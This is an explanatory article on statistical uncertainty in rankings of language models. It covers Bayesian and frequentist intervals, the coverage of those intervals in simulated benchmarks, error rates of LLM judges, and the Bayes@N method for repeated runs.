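# Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in language model rankings: priors, sensitivity analysis and the coverage of credible intervals

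## What is uncertain in a ranking of language models

Developers and buyers often rank large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by their results on benchmarks, which are sets of questions or tasks. A ranking can be wrong because chance favoured one model, since models answer partly at random and a benchmark has a limited number of questions. An assumption behind the scores may also be false, most importantly the assumption that whoever marked the answers did so correctly. Evaluators who report any uncertainty usually report the uncertainty due to chance, as a margin of error. Uncertainty about the assumptions is harder to quantify. Bayesian statistics offers one way to try, by describing uncertainty about any unknown quantity with a probability distribution.

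### How a ranking is made

Each model in the comparison, or candidate, answers every question, and the evaluator ranks the candidates by their average grade. A program can grade multiple-choice answers with an answer key. A diagnosis argued in prose or a long mathematical proof is harder to check, and the usual gold standard, a vote among several human experts, is expensive. Many evaluators therefore use another language model, an LLM judge, to score each answer against a rubric. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studies rankings made this way. It distinguishes the judge's score from the true score, which is the score an answer deserves by the key or the agreed human standard, whether or not anyone has observed it.

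An average score can estimate more than one quantity, so the evaluator first has to state which one the evaluation is meant to measure, called the estimand. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all questions like them. Benchmark accuracy may be all that matters for a driving-theory test with a published list of questions. Someone who wants to know which model is better at chemistry needs generalized accuracy, and has to allow for chance in which chemistry questions the benchmark contains. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark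 accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

Vossler and colleagues want a generalized ranking. They treat questions as drawn from a distribution and order the candidates by expected true score, based on the probability that a candidate earns each possible true score. If the only scores are wrong and right, this is the same as ordering the candidates by accuracy.

### Chance, sample size and assumptions

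A language model usually picks the words of its answer at random, using probabilities it computes, so it may get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) splits the score on a question into the average the model would reach over infinitely many attempts and the random difference between that average and the score on a single attempt.

An evaluator has only n questions and perhaps K attempts at each, so the average carries sampling error. Its variance (the square of its typical error) follows from Miller's split:

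(Var(x) + E[σ²]/K) / n

Here Var(x) measures how much the questions differ in difficulty for the model, and E[σ²] measures how much its scores on the same question vary. More attempts at each question shrink only the E[σ²] term, so reducing the rest of the variance requires more questions. In Miller's worked example, with difficulties spread evenly from impossible to trivial, a second attempt at every question cuts the variance by a third, and no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds.

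*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example in which two models answer the same 100 true-or-false questions, and each would give the same answers if asked again. One gets 50 right and the other 52. The lead of two is still weak evidence that the second model is better, because another draw of 100 equally good questions would typically change a score by about five.

The formula does not account for errors in the grades. An evaluator can raise n and K until the variance is negligible and still get a wrong ranking, for example because the answer key contains mistakes or the judge grades long answers too highly.

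### Two words with several meanings

Researchers distinguish aleatoric uncertainty (relating to chance) from epistemic uncertainty (relating to knowledge), but they disagree on how to use the terms. Vossler and colleagues use "aleatoric" for sampling variability, which a larger sample reduces, and "epistemic" for not knowing how good the judges are. Their use of "aleatoric" conflicts with the usual one in machine learning. The field's standard survey, *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019), treats aleatoric uncertainty as irreducible and epistemic uncertainty as reducible in principle.

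Most of the disagreement over "aleatoric" disappears once we specify what is uncertain. After a million tosses of a fair coin, the next toss is as uncertain as the first, but the average of the tosses is very close to one half. In machine-learning texts, the term usually refers to uncertainty about a single case, like the next toss, because the models predict single cases, whereas a ranking depends on averages. Miller calls Var(x) immutable, but the same formula divides it by n, so its contribution to the uncertainty of an average shrinks as n grows.

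In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) proves that the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty, doubt that vanishes with more training data, contradicts the usual way of measuring it. In the example used for the proof, all the training cases are of one type and have random labels. The task is to predict the label of a case of a second type, and a hidden switch sets the label for all cases of that type. More training cases of the first type give no information about the switch, but a single case of the second type reveals it. The standard measure counts all the doubt about the predicted label as epistemic, but the standard definition excludes it because more training data would not reduce it. Young concludes that an uncertainty can be called reducible only relative to a kind of data that somebody might collect. Some epistemic uncertainty can be reduced with more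 of the same data, but some, including most of the doubt about an LLM judge, can be reduced only with data from another source.

Whether an uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic also depends on the modeler. In engineering risk, *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) calls an uncertainty epistemic if the modeler thinks more data or a better model could reduce it, and aleatory if not. Modelers have a similar choice in evaluation. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) treats the wording of a prompt as a random draw from many possible wordings, but the judge as fixed, since evaluators pick their judges on purpose. Another modeler might treat the judge as a random draw too. Differences between judges would then average out over a large enough panel, but an error common to all of them would not.

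Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, find the existing discussion of these two terms incoherent. For "epistemic" alone, they list definitions based on density, information and variance, which are different quantities. They prefer to start from the decision someone has to make and the loss from a bad one. The complaint is fair, and work on LLM judges has already added another usage. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, reserves "aleatoric" for real disagreement among human experts and "epistemic" for the judge's uncertainty about where the experts stand.

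From here on, aleatoric uncertainty in a ranking means uncertainty from chance in the models' outputs and in the draw of questions. Its effect on an average shrinks as the evaluator collects more outputs and questions. Epistemic uncertainty means doubt about which assumptions hold, such as those about a judge's accuracy, and more data of the same kind may not remove it.

### Fourteen right against twelve

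Suppose that model A gets 14 of 20 questions right and model B gets 12, graded against a reliable answer key. The estimand is generalized accuracy, the share θ of all such questions that a model would get right. A Bayesian analysis begins with a prior, a probability distribution for θ before the data come in. The simplest choice is the uniform prior, under which every accuracy from 0 to 1 is equally probable. The analysis then weights each value of θ by how well it predicts the result, which for A means multiplying by θ¹⁴(1 − θ)⁶, and rescales the total to 1. The result is the posterior, the distribution for θ given the data. With a uniform prior, the posterior is a Beta distribution whose two parameters are one plus the number right and one plus the number wrong, which gives Beta(15, 7) for A and Beta(13, 9) for B. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends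 this posterior for small benchmarks.

The middle 95% of A's posterior runs from about 0.48 to 0.85. This range is a 95% credible interval: given the model and the prior, A's accuracy lies inside it with probability 95%. B's interval runs from about 0.38 to 0.78, so the two overlap over most of their length. To compare the models directly, one draws an accuracy from each posterior, notes which is larger, and repeats this many times. A comes out ahead in about 74% of the draws. (This treats the two results as independent. If both models answered the same 20 questions, the question-by-question record would usually allow a sharper comparison, since models tend to stumble on the same questions.)

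A 95% confidence interval looks similar to a credible interval, but its 95% describes the procedure that produces it. The textbook formula, 0.70 ± 1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 / 20), gives A a range of 0.50 to 0.90. If somebody repeated the evaluation many times with fresh questions and computed a new interval each time, 95% of those intervals should contain the true accuracy. The share that do contain it is the coverage. Nominal coverage is the share that the method is meant to deliver, and empirical coverage is the share observed when the true accuracy is known, for instance in a simulation. Bowyer and colleagues also judge credible intervals by their coverage, although a 95% credible interval guarantees 95% coverage only on average over accuracies drawn from the prior, not at each individual accuracy.

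In a ranking, each model's place is uncertain. We can estimate this uncertainty from the same random draws by sorting the models in each draw and recording their places. A is first in 74% of draws and second in 26%, so a 95% rank interval for A, meaning a range of places for its true rank, must run from 1st to 2nd, which rules nothing out when there are only two models. In a field of 19, an interval from 3rd to 7th would be informative. If the two models answered ten times as many questions and got the same shares right, 140 and 120 out of 200, the probability that A is better would rise to about 98% and A's rank interval would shrink to first place alone.

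### The same scores from an LLM judge

Now suppose that there is no answer key, and that 14 and 12 are the numbers of answers that an LLM judge passed. The judge may fail right answers and pass wrong ones. A confusion matrix is a table of the probabilities with which a judge gives each score to answers of each true score. With two scores it comes down to two numbers: q₁, the probability that the judge passes a right answer, and q₀, the probability that it fails a wrong one. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, writes the pass rate p as

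p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

which adds the right answers that pass to the wrong ones that slip through. Beta(15, 7) is still a sound posterior, but for p, and the evaluator wanted θ. Take pass rates of exactly 0.70 for A and 0.60 for B. Every row of this table reproduces them.

| The judge's behaviour | True accuracy of A | True accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Passes 90% of right answers and fails 80% of wrong ones, for both models | 0.71 | 0.57 |
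| Passes 80% of right answers and fails 60% of wrong ones, for both models | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Passes 90% of A's right answers and fails 60% of its wrong ones; for B, 80% and 90% | 0.60 | 0.71 |

In the bottom row, B is 11 points better than A, but the judge's leniency towards A's mistakes hides the difference. The other rows satisfy constancy, the assumption that a judge's confusion matrix is the same for every candidate. Under constancy, a pass-or-fail judge that does better than guessing ranks the candidates correctly, even when it gets the size of the gap wrong. Vossler and colleagues prove that on scales with three or more levels, constancy is not enough to guarantee the correct order.

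More questions would not help the evaluator choose between the rows. With 14,000 and 12,000 passes out of 20,000, the evaluator would know both pass rates to within a percentage point, but all four rows would fit as well as before. A quantity is identifiable if the distribution of the observed data determines it, so that unlimited data of that kind would be enough to work it out. The pass rates are identifiable, but the accuracies are identifiable only if the evaluator assumes or learns something about q₁ and q₀.

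Adding questions can make an interval misleading, because it narrows around the wrong number. In Messing's simulations, the coverage of ordinary 95% intervals falls as the number of questions grows, because extra questions don't reduce the variation that comes from the choice of judge and prompt. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, warn that treating unequal judges as equals can make an evaluation more confidently wrong as data accumulate. Asking the same judge again doesn't help much either, because averaging its verdicts reduces their random variation but not the judge's bias. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), judges agreed with themselves about 86% of the time at a common randomness setting, but with each other only 76% of the time.

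Fiedler found a real case much like the bottom row of the table. On the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with an answer key, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. A third model, Mistral Large, judged the answers, and its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind (95% interval 7.9 to 17.3). The quantity q₁ + q₀ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses, was about 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. This is the most severe failure Fiedler reports. Anyone who measured values this low should have doubted the judge, but measuring them required the answer key.

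Human grades for a sample of each model's answers would supply some of the missing information, but collecting them costs money. Without them, an evaluator can still treat the judge's error rates as unknown and give them a prior, which widens the intervals for the ranking to reflect uncertainty about the judge. The result then depends on that prior, no matter how many verdicts the judge gives. Vossler and colleagues therefore run a sensitivity analysis, repeating the analysis under different priors to see how much the ranking changes. They also place a prior, called a hyperprior, on the settings of those priors, so that a single analysis averages over them.

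## How often intervals contain the true accuracy in simulated benchmarks

Researchers can use simulation to test how well Bayesian intervals work when every grade is correct, which is useful to know before putting a prior on a judge's error rates. They pick a true accuracy, generate right and wrong answers from it, compute an interval from the answers alone, and check whether the interval contains the true accuracy.

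### Average coverage and coverage at one accuracy

A simulation draws a model's true accuracy θ from the prior, generates the model's answers to 20 questions, and computes the 95% credible interval. If it repeats this many times, 95% of the intervals will contain the true accuracy in the long run. Among the repetitions with a score of 14 out of 20, the true accuracies follow the posterior for that score, and the interval contains 95% of that posterior by construction. The same is true for every other score, and therefore for all the repetitions together.

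*Interval estimation in the presence of nuisance parameters. 1. Bayesian approach* gives a general proof that also covers models with several unknowns, as long as the average runs over all of them. An analysis with priors for both the accuracies and a judge's error rates therefore has the same guarantee, but only on average over hypothetical judges whose error rates follow the prior. *Approximate posterior recalibration* (2026) makes the same point about averages and adds that the guarantee fails if the true values are drawn from the posterior instead. An evaluator who fits a model to real results and simulates new true values from the fit therefore can't expect 95% coverage.

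The guarantee also doesn't apply to any single accuracy. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) distinguishes coverage averaged over the prior from pointwise coverage, the share of intervals that contain the truth when θ stays fixed and only the data vary. According to *Bayesian Workflow* (2020), coverage tends to be above the nominal level when the true value is near the centre of a single-peaked prior. Because the average is fixed, coverage must be below the nominal level for values further out.

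*Interval Estimation for Messy Observational Data* (2010) considers many laboratories, each studying a different unknown quantity, and the share whose intervals contain the truth. If the analyst's prior matches the distribution that generates the true values, this share equals the nominal level exactly. Even if the prior does not match, coverage approaches the nominal level at every true value as the sample grows, provided the model is "regular" and the prior rules nothing out. Estimating accuracy on a benchmark with a reliable answer key is a regular problem, so the choice of prior matters mainly when there are few questions.

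### A worked example with ten questions

On a benchmark of 10 questions with a uniform prior, a score of k right answers gives the posterior Beta(k + 1, 11 − k). An equal-tailed 95% interval leaves out 2.5% of the posterior probability at each end. The 11 possible scores give 11 possible intervals, so the coverage at any true accuracy θ is the sum of the probabilities of the scores whose intervals contain θ.

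At θ = 0.5, the intervals for scores from 2 to 8 out of 10 contain the true accuracy. The model scores in that range with probability 1,002/1,024, so coverage is 97.9%. At θ = 0.99, only the interval for a perfect score contains the true accuracy, because the interval for 9 out of 10 stops at about 0.977. A perfect score has probability 0.99¹⁰, so coverage is 90.4%. At θ = 0.999, coverage is zero because even the interval for a perfect score, which runs from 0.715 to 0.998, ends below the true accuracy.

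These figures are consistent with average coverage of exactly 95% because the uniform prior gives very little weight to accuracies above 0.998. The zero coverage is partly due to cutting equal tails from the posterior. A highest-density interval, the shortest range that holds 95% of the posterior, would run from 0.76 to 1 after a perfect score and would contain 0.999 about 99% of the time. The choice of interval makes little difference for most accuracies, but it matters when an evaluator tests strong models on easy questions, where accuracies are close to 1.

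### Simulated benchmarks of 3 to 100 questions

Bowyer and colleagues ran a large set of simulations to test several kinds of interval on small benchmarks. Most evaluation reports use intervals based on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. The theorem gives the textbook confidence interval, the observed share of correct answers plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Benchmarks for advanced abilities often have too few questions for the theorem to apply. The AIME mathematics competition has 15 problems, and a tool-use test from the software company LangChain has 20.

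Each experiment used 100 true accuracies drawn from a prior and 200 simulated datasets per accuracy at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000 datasets. Several kinds of interval were computed for every dataset, at 100 nominal levels from 80% to 99.5%. Five repetitions with different random seeds changed the coverage figures by only about a tenth of a percentage point, so simulation noise is not a concern.

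The basic setting has independent questions, one model and a uniform distribution of true accuracies. Five methods compete:

- The central-limit interval uses the textbook formula.
- The bootstrap draws new datasets from the observed answers, with replacement, 10,000 times, and takes the middle 95% of the resulting averages.
- The Wilson interval includes every θ that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed share, but computes the standard error from θ itself instead of from the observed share.
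- The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities and guarantees at least 95% coverage at every θ, so it is usually wider than necessary.
- The Bayesian interval takes the middle 95% of the Beta posterior.

When a model answers 10 of 10 questions correctly, the central-limit formula gives an interval from 1 to 1 because the estimated standard error is zero. The bootstrap gives the same interval because every resample contains only right answers. The Wilson interval runs from 0.72 to 1, and the Clopper-Pearson interval from 0.69 to 1.

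Both the central-limit and the bootstrap intervals contained the true accuracy too rarely. Even with 100 questions, nominal 95% central-limit intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. They were also wider than necessary for that coverage. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals had close to nominal coverage at every size, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend either for a single model on independent questions. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) had reached a similar conclusion in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*. They called the coverage of the textbook interval chaotic and said the usual rules for when it is safe to use are untrustworthy. For small samples, they recommended either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval with the Jeffreys prior, which puts somewhat more weight near 0 and 1 than the uniform prior does.

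So for the simplest problem, a Bayesian analysis has no special advantage over a good frequentist formula, though the case for it is stronger where no such formula is available.

### Questions that come in groups

A reading test may ask five questions about each passage. If a model misunderstands a passage it may get all five wrong, so 100 questions on 20 passages carry less information than 100 unrelated questions. Bowyer and colleagues model this dependence between questions with a Beta-binomial distribution, which they use to generate simulated datasets.

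1. Draw the overall accuracy θ from a uniform distribution. This is the quantity to estimate.
2. Draw a number d from a Gamma(1, 1) distribution, which has mean 1. It controls how similar the passages are in difficulty.
3. For each passage t, draw a local accuracy θₜ from Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ)). Its average is θ, and a smaller d spreads the local accuracies further apart.
4. Mark each question on passage t as right with probability θₜ.

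The correlation between two questions on the same passage is 1/(d + 1). With d = 1 it is one half, so 20 passages of five questions carry about as much information as 33 independent questions.

To estimate θ, the analysis integrates out the local accuracies. The number of right answers on a passage with Nₜ questions then follows a Beta-binomial distribution that depends only on θ and d. The analysis draws 10,000 pairs (θ, d) from the prior and weights each pair by the probability of the observed passage scores under that pair. It then resamples the pairs in proportion to their weights and takes the middle 95% of the resampled θ values. This technique, called importance sampling, takes about 20 lines of Python and runs in a fraction of a second.

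Miller recommends a frequentist alternative, the clustered standard error, which adds to the textbook formula a term for the correlation within passages. On small simulated benchmarks, neither the intervals with this correction nor those that ignored the grouping had the right coverage. Only the Bayesian interval from the clustered model had the right coverage throughout. Bowyer and colleagues knew of no ready-made frequentist method for such data, so they compared the Bayesian interval with general-purpose tools.

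### Two models, and scores that are not averages

To compare two models that answered different questions, or for which only totals are available, the Bayesian method draws from the two Beta posteriors and subtracts, as in the example of 14 right against 12. The central-limit interval for the difference had coverage far below nominal in small samples. For the odds ratio (the odds that one model is right divided by the odds for the other), the standard frequentist interval comes from inverting Fisher's exact test. These intervals were too wide instead, and with three questions per model, 43.5% of them were infinitely wide.

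The paired simulation, in which both models answer the same questions, draws two accuracies from uniform distributions and a correlation ρ from a distribution that favours positive values and has a mean of one third. For each question, it draws two correlated numbers from normal distributions, one per model, and marks a model right if its number is above zero. It sets the mean of each model's distribution so that the probability of a positive number equals the model's true accuracy. The Bayesian analysis again uses importance sampling, this time over the two accuracies and ρ. In small samples, all the non-Bayesian methods fell well short of nominal coverage.

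Some benchmarks report an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of a model's positive answers that are correct) with recall (the share of actual positives that it finds). F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is not an average over questions and the central limit theorem does not apply to it directly. Bowyer and colleagues put a uniform prior on the probabilities of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives, then drew from the posterior and computed F1 for each draw. The resulting intervals contained the true F1 score at close to the nominal rate, while bootstrap intervals contained it too rarely.

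### When the truth does not come from the prior

These results are circular for the Bayesian intervals, because the true accuracies in the main experiments come from the same prior that the Bayesian analysis uses. Good average coverage is therefore mathematically guaranteed if the intervals are computed correctly. The experiments are still a fair test of the central-limit and bootstrap intervals, which have no such guarantee, but they test only the computation of the Bayesian intervals. *Bayesian Workflow* recommends this procedure, called simulation-based calibration, for checking whether an approximate algorithm matches the posterior it is supposed to compute.

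Bowyer and colleagues reply that they chose uniform priors so that the benchmark results alone would determine the error bars. A more informative prior could make the intervals narrower, but choosing the best one would require knowing the true distribution of accuracies, which is usually unknown. They also repeated every experiment with true accuracies drawn from other distributions, while keeping the uniform prior in the analysis. These included Beta(10, 10), which puts most accuracies between 0.3 and 0.7, and Beta(100, 20), which puts most between 0.76 and 0.90, as for a group of strong models. They also included Beta(20, 100), the mirror image of Beta(100, 20).

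With independent questions, the mismatch made the Bayesian intervals too wide, but this effect shrank quickly as the number of questions grew. By direct calculation, nominal 95% intervals cover a true accuracy drawn from Beta(10, 10) about 98.5% of the time with three questions and 96% with ten. For Beta(100, 20), the figures are about 95% and 96%. In the clustered setting, the Bayesian intervals' coverage stayed close to nominal under all three distributions.

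A harder test keeps the true accuracy fixed. Bowyer and colleagues used 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95, with 3,000 datasets for each, and report much the same behaviour as with the mismatched priors. For one model and independent questions, exact binomial calculation gives the coverage of nominal 95% intervals at these three values:

| True accuracy | Interval | 3 questions | 10 | 30 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
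| 0.5 | Bayesian, uniform prior | 100% | 97.9% | 95.7% | 94.3% |
| 0.5 | Central-limit | 75.0% | 89.1% | 95.7% | 94.3% |
| 0.8 | Bayesian, uniform prior | 99.2% | 96.7% | 96.4% | 94.1% |
| 0.8 | Central-limit | 48.0% | 88.6% | 94.6% | 93.3% |
| 0.95 | Bayesian, uniform prior | 85.7% | 91.4% | 93.9% | 96.6% |
| 0.95 | Central-limit | 13.5% | 40.0% | 78.2% | 87.7% |

In these simulations, the Bayesian interval's coverage is never worse than the central-limit interval's and is often much better, but it falls below 95% for a very accurate model on a small benchmark. The central-limit interval also has its lowest coverage there. When the true accuracy is 0.95 and the benchmark has ten questions, the model usually gets a perfect score, which gives the interval zero width, so it misses the true accuracy.

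The fixed-value experiments with two models set the first model's accuracy at 0.5, 0.8 or 0.95 and the second's at the same value or 3 or 8 points lower. When both models answered the same questions, the Bayesian and central-limit intervals had very similar coverage if the models were equally good. As the gap in accuracy grew, the Bayesian intervals' coverage stayed closer to the nominal level. The recommendation therefore stands despite the circularity, but the near-perfect curves in the main experiments overstate how closely coverage will match the nominal level for the particular models someone wants to rank.

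### The evalstats simulations

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested a wider set of methods to choose the defaults for evalstats, a Python package that analyses evaluation results. The simulations use 12 fixed pass rates from 0.02 to 0.98 for pass-or-fail scores. They also cover continuous scores and five-point ratings, some with most results near one end of the scale. None of the simulations draws the truth from an analyst's prior. A second set of tests uses real results from 15 model-benchmark pairs and from six models run on a further group of benchmarks. Each trial in this set draws a small subset of a benchmark's questions, and the average over the full benchmark serves as the truth.

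The simulation for a single model with pass-or-fail scores used 2,000 datasets for each combination of pass rate and sample size. The worst case below is the lowest coverage for any combination.

| Nominal 95% interval | Average coverage | With 15 questions | Worst case | Average on real results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central-limit | 82.6% | 69.1% | 16.6% | 90.6% |
| Bootstrap | 82.5% | 69.4% | 16.6% | 91.0% |
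| Wilson | 95.3% | 95.6% | 90.8% | 95.8% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 97.6% | 98.6% | 95.0% | 97.5% |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 95.6% | 96.3% | 89.0% | 95.6% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 94.9% | 96.7% | 81.0% | 95.9% |

This is better evidence for the Bayesian interval than the main experiments of Bowyer and colleagues, because the design did not guarantee the result. The worst case of 81% shows the same weakness as the worked example. For a pass rate of 0.98 and ten questions, the uniform-prior interval has an exact coverage of 82%. The Wilson interval avoids this problem and has almost the same average width, so it is safer if the models may be close to perfect.

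For two models on the same questions, Arawjo reports that the Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues gets worse beyond about 125 questions. Their own simulations stopped at 100. More data should make the prior matter less, so the likely cause is numerical. The method draws 10,000 candidate values from the prior whatever the size of the benchmark, and as the posterior narrows, fewer of them land where it has any weight. By a rough calculation for two models that each get 70% right, the 10,000 draws are equivalent to at most about 210 draws from the posterior with 125 questions, and about 26 with 1,000. The ends of a 95% interval depend on the outermost few per cent of the draws, so they become erratic. An approximate formula that the code uses for correlated bell curves may add to the error. If this explanation is right, more draws or a better sampling algorithm would fix the problem without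 changing the model or the prior.

On simulated benchmarks of up to 100 questions, the paired Bayesian intervals contained the true value 97.4% of the time on average and 89.0% in the worst case. Arawjo prefers an older frequentist formula by Bonett and Price, an adjusted form of the central-limit interval, which averaged 97.9% with a worst case of 91.7%. The formula wrongly indicated a difference between equal models 1.2% of the time, compared with 2.3% for the Bayesian method, and ran about 80 times faster. The difference in coverage is small, and each paired combination had only 300 simulated datasets, so a method with exactly 95% coverage would still produce a few results near 91% by chance. The Bayesian method also detected real differences more often, in 24.4% of cases compared with 20.4%. The difference in speed matters little, since the Bayesian method takes only about five milliseconds.

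For samples of 15 to 100, evalstats uses these intervals by default:

- For pass-or-fail scores, it uses Wilson for one model and Bonett-Price for the difference between two.
- For continuous scores, it converts averages to a log-odds scale, where they have no upper or lower limit, and computes a standard t-interval there.
- For ratings on a short scale, it uses the log-odds method for one model and a Bayesian interval with a weak prior for the difference between two.

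Arawjo nevertheless presents all of them as confidence intervals, mostly for convenience. Priors can be hard for users to construct, many Bayesian methods need heavier computation, and several of the intended audiences expect frequentist output. Some of the Bayesian intervals in the tests were also too wide. For a single pass rate, the Jeffreys interval scored slightly better overall than Wilson on the simulated data, but Arawjo chose Wilson for consistency. Arawjo also grants that Bayesian probability statements are closer to how people already read confidence intervals, and calls a fully Bayesian version an exciting direction.

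### Many comparisons at once

In a ranking of 20 candidates, if each candidate's interval has a 95% chance of containing its true accuracy and the errors are independent, all 20 intervals will contain the true accuracies only 36% of the time. An evaluator who wants a better chance that all 20 are right has to widen each interval.

Arawjo compares eight prompts for a small model that sorts customer-support tickets. Humans labeled 120 tickets with the correct categories, and repeated draws of 20 tickets simulate small evaluations. In 43% of draws, the highest-scoring prompt is not the best one. Individual bootstrap intervals for the 28 pairwise differences between prompts contain the true difference 88% of the time. Even after the Šidák correction, which widens the intervals to allow for the number of comparisons, about 90% of draws have at least one bootstrap interval that misses the true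 difference. With Bonett-Price intervals and the same correction, only 0.6% of draws do.

With 20 tickets, though, the reliable intervals are so wide that they rule out the worst prompt in only 3% of draws, so a ranking based on them will often leave nearly all the prompts tied. With 80 tickets, they rule out the worst prompt in 97% of draws.

These experiments measure how often intervals contain the true accuracies and the differences between them, not how often rank intervals contain the true ranks. Simultaneous intervals for every pairwise difference limit the ranks each candidate can have, but 95% coverage for each accuracy does not imply 95% coverage for each rank.

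### What changes when a judge marks the answers

All the simulations above use one attempt at each question and generate scores that are correct by definition. Good coverage in them therefore shows that an interval accounts for the random variation from using a limited set of questions, but not that it accounts for a judge's mistakes. Arawjo separately simulates biased judges and corrects for them with a sample of human labels.

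The omission matters more as a benchmark grows. One judge in the earlier table passes 80% of right answers and fails 60% of wrong ones, so a model with a true accuracy of 0.75 has a pass rate of 0.70. If an evaluator treats the judge's verdicts as correct, the uniform-prior interval contains the true accuracy about 78% of the time with 100 questions and about 5% with 1,000. The Wilson interval would do no better, since the two methods give nearly the same interval at these sizes.

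## Randomness in model outputs, measured by repeated runs

The simulated benchmarks allow one attempt at each question. An evaluator can measure the randomness in a model's outputs directly by running the same questions many times. In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) use such runs to compute a model's average score and a credible interval for it. They call the method Bayes@N, where N is the number of runs.

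### The Bayes@N formulas

The model answers each of M questions N times, and a grader puts every answer into one of C + 1 categories, numbered 0 to C. With C = 1, the categories are wrong and right. A longer rubric might add partly right answers or refusals. The evaluator gives each category k a weight wₖ, for example 0 for wrong, 0.5 for partly right and 1 for right.

On each question, the model has an unknown probability of producing an answer in each category. The estimand is the weighted score these probabilities imply, averaged over the M questions. When the only categories are right and wrong, this is benchmark accuracy. The prior for each question is a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two categories. A uniform prior has the same effect as adding one imaginary answer to each category. The evaluator can also add real answers from D earlier runs,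 such as runs of a previous version of the model.

Let nᵢₖ be the number of new answers to question i in category k, and dᵢₖ the number of earlier ones. The total count for each question is T = 1 + C + D + N, and the posterior mean probability of category k on question i is

pᵢₖ = (1 + dᵢₖ + nᵢₖ) / T

The posterior mean μ and variance σ² of the model's score are then

μ = (1/M) Σᵢ Σₖ wₖpᵢₖ

σ² = (1 / (M²(T + 1))) Σᵢ [Σₖ wₖ²pᵢₖ − (Σₖ wₖpᵢₖ)²]

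The sums run over all questions i and all categories k. The square bracket is larger for questions on which the model's score varies more from run to run. Both formulas are exact for any number of questions and runs. The usual 95% interval, μ ± 1.96σ, also assumes a roughly bell-shaped posterior, which is reasonable when there are many questions.

Without earlier runs, the formula for μ depends on the model's results only through a, the plain weighted average of its scores:

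μ = (Σₖ wₖ + N·a) / (1 + C + N)

If every model has the same number of runs, only a differs between them, so the model with the higher average also has the higher μ. Bayes@N with a uniform prior therefore ranks models in the same order as plain averaging, and also estimates the uncertainty. The order can change if the models have different numbers of runs. For example, a model that gets 80% right over 8 runs has a μ of 0.740, which is lower than the 0.754 of a model that gets 76% right over 80 runs.

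Uniform priors on the separate questions imply a strong prior on their average. With 30 questions, that prior has a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of only 0.053, so a model that answers every question correctly in a single run gets a posterior mean of 0.67. This pull toward 0.50 weakens as runs accumulate. It shrinks the standard deviations and the gaps between models by the same factor, so it doesn't affect comparisons between models with equal numbers of runs.

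### Imitation models made of biased coins

Hariri and colleagues tested the method against a known ranking by simulating 11 models on 30 questions. Each simulated model is a set of 30 biased coins, one per question, and its true accuracy is the coins' average probability of heads. The true accuracies range from 0.233 to 0.733, and two models are exactly equal at 0.364.

After 80 runs, or 2,400 answers per model, the ranking by μ still placed a model with a true accuracy of 0.608 above one with 0.621. The two were indistinguishable at the 95% level, as they should have been on this evidence. In repeated simulations, 80 runs put this pair in the right order 83.7% of the time, close to the formulas' confidence of about 87%. Reaching 95% confidence took about 199 runs. At the 95% level, 80 runs sorted the 11 models into only seven groups.

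The simulation also included Pass@k, a common measure on coding and mathematics benchmarks, which estimates the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass@k gave the true order too, but it needed more runs because its estimates are noisier.

### Earlier runs as a prior

Hariri and colleagues also simulated a new generation of models to see whether runs of the old generation would help to rank it. They started with eight coin models and made small random changes to each one, 50,000 times. The changes altered the ranking in about 86% of cases, but the old and new rankings remained similar.

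With only a few runs of the new models, adding runs of the old ones as a prior made the ranking more accurate. With many old runs, such as 16 per question, the prior began to make the ranking less accurate as new runs came in, because the formula counts an old answer exactly as much as a new one. Suppose an update raises a model's accuracy from 0.60 to 0.70, and the evaluator has 16 old runs and 4 new ones on 30 questions. If both sets of runs match the true accuracies, the posterior mean is 0.61 and the standard deviation is at most 0.019. The old runs make the 95% interval narrower, but it excludes the new model's accuracy of 0.70.

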